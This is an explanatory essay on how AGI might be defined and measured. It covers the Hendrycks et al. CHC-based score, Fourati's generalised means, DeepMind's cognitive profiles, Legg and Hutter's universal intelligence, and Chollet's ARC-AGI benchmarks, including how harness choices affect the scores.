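AGI can be defined without first agreeing on a definition of human intelligence. Engineers define one mechanical horsepower as 550 foot-pounds of work per second, and they did not have to agree first on how strong a horse is. A committee could define AGI in the same way, by choosing a test and a pass mark. But a system that passed the test might lack other abilities that people associate with intelligence, just as a 100-horsepower engine cannot do everything that 100 horses can.

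In 1950 Alan Turing set aside the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague, and proposed his conversation test instead. Two judges can agree on the result without agreeing on what thinking is. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI without a theory of intelligence. It treats a claim that a system is AGI as undefined until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each occurs, a measure of performance and a limit on resources. Both approaches face the problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. If a machine passed Turing's test because it was good at imitating people, judges could agree that it had passed and still not know how much that mattered.

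### What thermometers can teach

The history of temperature suggests that measurement can begin before a good definition exists. Instrument makers sold thermometers for more than a century before physicists had a satisfactory theory of what the instruments measured. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes the circular problem early experimenters faced. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, they had to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer they already trusted.

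In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault got around this by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied how they were built. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he changed the density of the air. He therefore preferred air thermometers, without assuming any theory of heat.

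Chang does not conclude that temperature is whatever a thermometer reads. Under that view, called operationalism, each type of thermometer measures a separate quantity, so none can measure temperature better than another. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote similarly in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Sternberg and Kaufman call his definition empty and circular.

Human intelligence tests do fairly well on a check like Regnault's. According to Krakauer, general factors from separately designed test batteries have correlated at above 0.95. AI benchmarks also tend to rank models in a similar order, but they give different results for whether a model has reached human level. GPT-5, for example, came much closer to professionals on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. The comparison with temperature is also limited because a jagged profile of abilities has many dimensions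 rather than one.

### A shared definition, and reasons to doubt it will last

In *Defining Intelligence* (2024), Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai propose that intelligence is the maximum capacity to achieve new goals, through perception and thought in people and through computation in machines. This resembles Legg and Hutter's summary but requires the goals to be new. That requirement excludes answers a system has memorised, but it is hard to check because outsiders seldom know what a model's training data contained. Gignac and Szodorai also describe AGI as what the performances of different systems have in common, so their account, like Krakauer's, cannot by itself show whether a particular system qualifies.

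The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave a reason to doubt that any such proposal will end the dispute. He argued in 1956 that some concepts, including art and democracy, are essentially contested, meaning that competent people will always disagree about how to apply them, partly because using the word also expresses approval. Aguilera Briones argues that intelligence has several features of such concepts but leaves open whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions. A disagreement about how to apply the term arose in 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Their critics largely accepted what the model had done but denied that it counted as general intelligence.

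Martin and Halina observe that research on animals has the same difficulty. Researchers can watch the same behaviour and disagree about the ability behind it. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, tried to scrape off marks they could see only in a mirror. Gordon Gallup, who had devised this test of self-recognition for chimpanzees, was not convinced that the fish recognised themselves, because the marks resembled the parasites that cleaner wrasse eat.

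Gallie's argument makes it unlikely that everyone will accept a single definition, but it does not rule out a testable one. Researchers rate countries' democracy every year using fixed criteria, although political theorists still argue about what democracy is. A reader can check that a country meets the criteria and still disagree with the criteria. An AGI test could work the same way.

### Which definitions inherit the problem

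The dispute over human intelligence matters most for definitions that claim to measure intelligence itself. A score built on CHC theory depends on that theory's list of abilities and on the assumption that tests of them measure the same thing in machines as in people. The mathematical version of Legg and Hutter's definition depends on treating intelligence as success at achieving goals. A critic could accept a system's score on either measure and still deny that the score measures its intelligence.

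Definitions based on "cognitive tasks", such as Google DeepMind's, don't require a theory of what produces good performance, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are cognitive. If people disagreed about 10% of tasks, as Thorndike's rough guess suggests, and the pass mark was 95%, the disputed tasks could determine whether a system counted as AGI.

Economic definitions of AGI mostly avoid the need to define intelligence. OpenAI's charter mentions work rather than intelligence, and METR's definition concerns the automation of jobs. An auditor who applied them would still have to settle their vague terms, but wouldn't have to decide what intelligence is. That question returns if someone takes a good result as proof that the system could also handle work it wasn't tested on, because that is a claim about its general ability.

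## Can AGI be defined by matching human mental abilities?

Psychologists already test people's reasoning, memory and other mental abilities, so researchers could define AGI as a machine that does as well as a person on the same kinds of test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, defining AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Its 33 signatories include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, from which the paper takes its list of abilities.

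The definition leaves out physical skills and the specialised knowledge that particular jobs require. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer the score as a prediction of how much work a system can automate. They treat AI that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people as a separate milestone, which they call "Replacement AI".

### Ten domains, worth 10% each

The test has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and each domain consists of narrower abilities worth a few per cent or less. A system's AGI score is the sum of its scores in the ten domains, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. The table gives the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

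| Domain (maximum 10%) | Examples of the tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve competition problems in algebra | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a set of patterns | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reverse a list; answer questions about a film | 2% | 4% |
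| Long-term memory storage | Recall a short story two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotating it | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Read a passage quickly; react to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

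The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.

Some of the tasks come from psychologists' test batteries. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by an unexplained rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. A system earns 1% if it makes fewer than 15 errors. In Raven's matrices, each puzzle is a grid of patterns with one missing. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles, present them both as pictures and in words, and compare the system's score with those of the human population. In each format, a system earns 1% if it reaches the 50th percentile, 2% if it reaches the 90th, and nothing otherwise.

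Other thresholds come from school exams and AI benchmarks. For example, a system gets full marks for science if it earns the top grade in two of three subjects in the American Advanced Placement exams. About a fifth of candidates earn that grade.

The thresholds are therefore higher than the phrase "a well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, rather than just someone with a college degree. A history graduate who has forgotten her calculus would score lower. The paper doesn't report a total score for a sample of actual graduates, so nobody knows how far below 100% most of them would be.

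To test long-term memory, the tester shows the system a story, a phone number or several faces with names, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experience, and then asks in a new session what it remembers. The new session prevents the system from rereading the material, which a language model can do in psychologists' digit tests. Systems can also reread the material in the tests of working memory for text, on which both models got full marks.

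### What the scores say about GPT-5 and later models

GPT-5 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4. At least 12 of those points were for handling images and sound, for which GPT-4 scored nothing. These abilities made GPT-5 broader, which is a different kind of progress from its gains in mathematics (6 points) and on-the-spot reasoning (7 points). Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which was their largest gap.

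These results are for models from 2025 or earlier. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. Later models are much more capable, so 57% is probably too low for the best current systems, but the total cannot show by how much.

The memory gap may have closed more slowly than the others. Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that in February Hassabis described models as still "kind of frozen" when developers release them. He named continual learning, the ability to keep adapting through experience, as one of the things AGI still required. One developer's opinion, even a well-informed one, can't replace a test result.

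### Weights and the choice of domains

In people, scores on tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on other mental tests well. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this may not hold for AI systems, and they weight every domain equally because they do not know which abilities matter most in a machine. CHC theory therefore supplies the list of abilities but helps little in deciding how much each should count.

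Equal weights are still a choice. Planning counts for 1% of the total, the same as knowledge of popular culture. The total also depends on how the domains are divided. Earlier versions of CHC theory treated the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one broad ability. If the test did the same and weighted the nine remaining domains equally, GPT-5 would score 61%. Keeping all ten domains but counting long-term storage double would give 52%. These changes move the total by only a few points, so the finding that GPT-5 fell well short of 100% doesn't depend on the exact weights.

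In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, explains why he signed the paper despite disagreeing with some of its details. He calls the choice of weights fairly arbitrary and warns that developers can game benchmarks. But he strongly supports the attempt to describe what a mind as flexible and general as a human's would involve, and the definition is close to one he had proposed himself.

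He also thinks economic definitions, the main alternative, are worse because they mix facts about wages and capital with facts about cognition. The iPhone, for example, has earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars without being intelligent. His objection is weaker against a trial that measures how well a system does a job, because that tests ability directly.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly address the worry about gaming. They define AGI by tasks rather than fixed datasets, and usually treat a high score on a named benchmark as necessary but insufficient. They advise testers to rephrase questions in case a developer has trained on them, and to use the best tests available. Marcus also wants the tests to change, because he fears that the paper might otherwise enshrine what researchers understood in 2025.

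This flexibility makes the definition less operational. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different scores and leave readers to decide whose judgement is reasonable. Two testers who chose different tasks could disagree in good faith about whether a system had reached 100%, whereas two driving examiners should usually agree about a candidate. If the tests become harder, a later model's score will not be comparable with GPT-5's 57%.

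### Should strengths make up for weaknesses?

Suppose one system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, while another scores 90% in all ten. Both average 90%. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so it is 0% for the first system, because of its single zero, and 90% for the second.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, comparing a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

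Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the domain scores, expressed as fractions between 0 and 1, their generalised mean is

Mₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/*p*)

Mₚ is the ordinary average when *p* is 1. As *p* falls, weak domains pull the result down more. The formula is undefined when *p* is 0, so the geometric mean, its limit as *p* approaches 0, is used there. Fourati calculates Mₚ for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

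Using the scores from the first version of the paper, he finds that GPT-5's mean is 58% when *p* is 1, 50% when *p* is 0.5, 16% when *p* is 0 and 0% when *p* is −0.5. The average over the whole range is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage, which would normally make its geometric mean 0%. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces every zero with 0.000001 to keep a single zero from making the whole mean zero. This floor is arbitrary, and raising it to 0.001 would double the geometric mean. The final score is less sensitive to the floor and would be about 22% with true zeros.

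The range of *p* matters much more. GPT-5's means are close to zero for nearly all negative values of *p*, so the negative half of the range adds very little to its score. If Fourati had averaged from 0 to 1 instead, GPT-5 would have scored a little over 45%.

Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Fourati points out in support of his measure that 24% is closer to these scores than 58% is. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves and its percentage of human ability are on different scales.

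He also regards 24% as an upper bound, because using geometric means within each domain would lower several domain scores. On-the-spot reasoning would fall from 70% to 19%, mainly because GPT-5 got no marks for adaptation, which the card-sorting test measures. But a zero in these data often means only that a system missed a threshold. The card-sorting test is all or nothing, so with the same floor, a system with GPT-5's other reasoning scores would get 76% for the domain if it made 14 errors on the test and 19% if it made 15.

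The choice among these means doesn't change which systems count as AGI under the original definition. No domain score can exceed 100%, so each mean reaches 100% only when every domain does. The choice does matter when people use the score to measure progress or set a lower pass mark, such as 95%.

Fourati is right that an average can hide a serious weakness, but a geometric mean falls to zero if any ability is missing, which gives strange results for people. A professor who was born deaf and uses sign language could score 0% for auditory processing, and therefore 0% overall. Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, but still scored normally on intelligence tests. He also depended on care for the rest of his life, which supports Fourati's claim that a severe imbalance impairs a person. How much a missing ability should lower the total therefore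 depends on which ability it is, and neither the average nor the geometric mean takes this into account.

### DeepMind's profiles

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, has no total. It divides cognition into ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
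- problem solving
- social cognition

Problem solving and social cognition each combine several of the other eight faculties. The researchers drew on brain imaging, experiments and studies of patients as well as test scores. Mathematics and reading are separate domains in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, but here they are only parts of broader faculties. The researchers recommend measuring speed but do not count it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

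The evaluation has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent body checks both the tasks and the results.
2. They give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have at least completed secondary school.
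3. For each faculty, they report what percentage of the people in the sample the system outperformed. These ten percentages are its cognitive profile.

This specifies the reference group much more precisely than "a well-educated adult" does, and it compares the machine's scores with those of actual people. But DeepMind sets no threshold for AGI. Its researchers write that a system that lagged behind humans in even one faculty could not match the generality of human intelligence, which amounts to a necessary condition, but they give no sufficient one. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, they would want further scrutiny before drawing any conclusions. The profiles they show are hypothetical, so the framework has not yet produced a score for an existing system.

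One of their hypothetical systems scores above the human median in every faculty. Most people in the sample would fail a definition of AGI that required this. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, however, and if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be one in 11. A definition of AGI may reasonably require more than most people can do, but calling that standard "human-level" would be misleading.

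DeepMind's framework also needs tests that do not yet exist. The researchers found the largest gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026, DeepMind launched a contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website, offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five faculties.

Winners have described two of the entries. *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from Eros Innovation, reports that two of the company's researchers won one of the four grand prizes with a test called GAUGE. It checks whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure, since a model may estimate its uncertainty accurately and still answer. The researchers ran it on eight models with questions in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, but the press release gives no scores. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a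 DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon reports that he and a partner won a prize in the executive functions category.

The contest helps with the first stage of the evaluation. DeepMind asked entrants to try their tests on leading AI models, but somebody still has to give the chosen tests to a representative sample of adults. Until then, GAUGE scores could show whether one model handles doubt better than another, but not how either compares with people.

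### Tools that stand in for a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues usually ban external tools from tests of memory and knowledge, though they allow web search for questions about current affairs. They call workarounds that hide a weakness "capability contortions." For example, a user can make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by pasting months of documents into its input. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and becomes impractical when a task requires weeks of accumulated context. A search tool can likewise keep a model from inventing facts, but it doesn't give the model a lasting memory of its own experience.

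DeepMind's researchers prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how their products work, the parts may be hard to separate, and results for the model alone would not show how the product performs in use. They accept that a better harness can make the same model look more intelligent, much as a calculator might for a person. They also acknowledge that when a system looks up historical events, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

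Whether a test should allow search depends on what the tester wants to know. Banning it makes sense in a memory test, just as a psychologist would not let a patient consult a diary during one. But an employer who wants a system to follow last month's instructions has little reason to care whether it stored them in the model's parameters or in a file.

The AGI score can also depend on whether a feature counts as a tool or as part of the system. Some AI products keep notes about a user and feed them back to the model in later conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues ban "external tools" from the long-term memory tests, but their example is internet search, which leaves it unclear whether such notes are external. A tester who treated the notes as part of the system might award it several points for long-term storage, while one who deleted them before the test might award none.

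## Can AGI be defined by how well a system learns new things?

The tests in *A Definition of AGI* mostly record what a system can already do. A person with little schooling could do badly on them and still learn faster than people who did well. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) calls tests of this kind static and contrasts them with dynamic tests, in which a tester sets a series of problems and gives feedback after each attempt. The score reflects how well the person adapts. Psychologists seldom use dynamic tests because the tester needs a long time with each person and may favour some people. When the test-taker is a machine, a program can do the tester's job.

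A measure of learning must also account for speed, because a very simple program with unlimited time can solve many problems by trying every possible answer. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter expressed the ability to learn as a formula. The AI researcher François Chollet later defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and designed puzzles to test that efficiency.

### Universal intelligence

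In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent acts in an environment. At each step it chooses an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Nobody gives the agent the rules, so it has to learn them from what happens. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−K(*μ*)) × V(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
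- *μ* is an environment. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer program could simulate and that never pays out a total reward of more than 1.
- V(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

The factor 2^(−K(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simpler environments count more. Legg and Hutter justified this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits what they have seen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The principle's success in science may depend on regularities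 in this world that other possible environments lack.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding K(*μ*) requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, which means that an estimate can approach the true value without anybody knowing how close it is. Legg and Veness approximated Υ by generating environments from random programs in a tiny language and averaging the agent's rewards.

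### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In Legg and Hutter's theory, an idealised computer called the reference machine determines the language, and choosing a different machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. On one machine, the maze has a complexity of 1 bit and the card game 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine, the complexities are swapped, and so are the weights.

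| Agent | Reward in the maze | Reward in the card game | Υ if the maze is simpler | Υ if the card game is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.9/2 + 0.2/8 = 0.475, which makes it almost twice as intelligent as B. On the second, B is about twice as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed.

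Mathematicians can limit this effect but not remove it. A fixed program called an interpreter can translate one language into another, so an environment's complexity in the two languages differs by at most the interpreter's length. But a 100-bit interpreter could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. A committee could agree on a machine and get comparable scores, but the formula provides no basis for choosing that machine over another.

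José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a practical variant in 2010. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts running time, and tested the agent on a finite sample of environments. The tester can stop at any point, but longer tests give better estimates. In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a version of this test to people and to Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, and the two scored similarly. Since people can learn far more than Q-learning can, the test evidently missed much of what makes people intelligent.

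Universal intelligence also sets no threshold for AGI. Nobody knows what a human would score on this scale, so a committee that adopted it would still have to choose a pass mark.

### Skill, prior knowledge and experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, published in November 2019, Chollet, then at Google, argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or large amounts of training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, became stronger than any human after playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. That is about 45 times the 110,000 or so games a professional would play in thirty years at ten games a day.

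Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. In simplified form, its efficiency on one task is

GD / (P + E)

where GD is the generalisation difficulty (how far the task differs from what the system has practised), P is the relevant knowledge it started with and E is the relevant experience it received. Suppose two systems learn a game equally well, with GD = 0.6 and P = 0.1 for both. If the first needed experience of 0.2 and the second 1.1, the first has an efficiency of 2 and the second only 0.5.

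The full definition averages such results over a chosen range of tasks. It measures knowledge and difficulty by Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. As a practical test, Chollet created a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, simple counting and basic geometry. Nearly everyone has this knowledge, so differences in scores should mostly reflect how well people or machines handle something new.

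ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition specifies the reference group loosely ("a human") and the level more clearly, but "any skill" covers a very large number of skills.

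### Three generations of puzzles

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to six, with a "before" and an "after" in each pair. The solver has to work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives the example of a rule that removes everything except the largest structure.

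ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder to combine and interpret. In one task, a legend at the top of the grid pairs shapes with colours. The solver has to notice that the number of holes in a shape determines its colour, and colour the other shapes to match.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced single puzzles with games. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player gets no instructions and has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what is dangerous and how to win. The rules build up from level to level, so the player has to remember what worked earlier.

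The average person scores well below 100% on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, although the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the tasks. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said at an AI Engineer conference that his team had tested more than 400 people in San Diego for ARC-AGI-2. Every task in the benchmark was one that some people had solved, but the average participant got about 60%. On the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, Solim LeGris and colleagues found in 2024 that people averaged 64%. A system that scored 80% on either test would therefore do better than the average person but still fall below the "human" score of 100%.

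ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the score for a completed level as

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it earns 1%. Thinking costs nothing, because only actions that change the game count. This comes closer than the earlier tests to Chollet's definition, since the number of actions measures how much experience the player needed.

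According to The Decoder, the baseline for each game at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize described it as the median among players who completed the level, which is easier to match. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player took 15, an AI that took 20 would score 25% against the first baseline and 56% against the second. If the scoring changed along with the description, scores from March and September are not strictly comparable, though such a change could not turn a score below 1% into one above 60%.

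### How fast the scores rose

| Version | Launched | Best early AI result | Later AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 75.7% (December 2024), 98.5% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | A few per cent (March 2025) | 54% (December 2025), 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 30.16% (July 2026), 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

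The first version of the benchmark remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. Language models scored poorly on it until December 2024, when an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, lasted less than two years. When it came out, Claude 3.7 scored 0.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1.3%, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. By December 2025, ARC Prize reported scores of 37.6% for the best commercial model and 54% for a system built around another model. That system used what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls a refinement loop, in which a program proposes a solution, checks it and uses the result to improve the next attempt. Teams in ARC Prize's own contest, which had to spend much less, reached only 24%.

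The third version lasted about five months before a system scored close to 100%. In the first edition of the foundation's paper, the best score at release was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A revision in April raised the best score to 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and, in November, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2. It gives one score per model, so a reader has to know which harness produced it before comparing it with either of Astra's scores.

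Smaller models in the list show that a high score on one version of the test guarantees little about the next. A DeepSeek model from October 2026 scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. If ARC-AGI-2 measured learning in general, we would expect the model to have done much better on ARC-AGI-3.

### What 62.7% and 99.9% measure

Both of Astra's September scores came from the same set of private games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, so the rest of its reasoning is lost between requests. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

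Human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next, but with the Standard harness, the model keeps only its written notes. Retaining the reasoning raised scores more than extra thinking did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved with both, it was also about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter.

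OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and use compaction. OpenAI was puzzled that a model that could solve open problems in mathematics did so badly at these games.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike and because the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The first reason is strong. Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and so did not separate the effect of a better model from that of better software. The second reason is weaker because the foundation defines AGI by comparing a system with people, and people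 do not have to write down everything they want to remember.

Whether a harness is fair under Chollet's definition depends on what it contributes. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness that researchers had designed by hand, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That harness contained knowledge about the familiar game, and much of the skill therefore came from its designers. The Provider Adapter preserves reasoning without adding knowledge of any particular game. Astra's 99.9% is therefore a reasonable measure of how well it learned the games as part of OpenAI's product, but its 62.7% is better for comparing it with other models on the Standard harness.

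Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, says that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from the official 30.16% to 99.95%. This claim is harder to assess because it comes from the vendor and the harness may have benefited from knowledge of the public games. Ruling that out would require an independent run on private games.

Astra's efficiency was the more surprising result, because ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they eventually won. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

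In a separate trial, Astra was allowed to write and run code. For the maze game, it first wrote a program to find its way around, then added rules for combat and another program to predict the patrols. People in the baseline group had no such tools, so the foundation treats that trial as a test of the model and its tools together.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. The whole benchmark has 135 games, so the run cost at least $139 a game, while human participants received about $18 for each game they completed. Chollet's definition does not include price, but price would matter to an employer, and a definition of AGI that ignores it leaves one of the test conditions unspecified.

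### Why a perfect score would not prove AGI

Unlike OpenAI's president, the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation. A person who starts a business or brings up a child has to cope with unclear goals and with other people who change their behaviour.

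A system can also get a high score by being trained for the test. Cognizant reports that it trained a model with just 75 million parameters only on ARC data, and that the model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. The model could not hold a conversation or write a program, yet its score was close to the 75.7% that o3 got on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It scored only about 17% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, which exposed some of its limits.

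Large developers have an incentive to prepare for these tests too. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores for their models in 2025. Keeping the games private stops developers from training on the exact questions, but they can still train on thousands of similar games. Chollet's formula would count that practice as experience. Counting the actions a model takes in a new game leaves out this practice and everything else the model learned in training, so Astra may need less experience than a person during a game but vastly more before it starts.

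The rise in scores is still meaningful. In spring 2026, Chollet's view was that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement came within months, and Astra achieved it on games it had not seen.

The foundation uses its tests to look for the remaining gaps between people and machines. TBPN Digest (2026), a news summary, reported in March that work on a fourth version had begun, that a fifth was planned, and that people could declare AGI when the foundation ran out of gaps to test. In September the foundation said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. Few people could pass a test of recursive self-improvement, so such a test would no longer measure something ordinary people find easy.

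This procedure can show that a system is not yet AGI, but it can't confirm that a system is AGI, because testers may miss a gap if they lack the money or imagination to find it. Somebody still has to decide when they have searched long enough.

### Can any system be general?

A different objection is that general intelligence cannot exist because no system could learn everything well. It draws on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. They show that no learning method beats guessing when averaged over every possible pattern. For example, suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to predict the third. Each of the four opening pairs can be followed by 0 or 1, so there are eight possible sequences. Whatever rule the program uses, it will be right for four of them and wrong for the other four.

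In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made the related argument that general intelligence does not exist and that humans are highly specialised. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but held that the human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

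LeCun answered by calculating that brains can sort visual signals into two groups in only a tiny fraction of the possible ways. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the brain can receive 2^1,000,000 different signals, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into two groups. He estimated that 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits would describe all the connections in a brain, so brains could sort the signals in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) of these ways.

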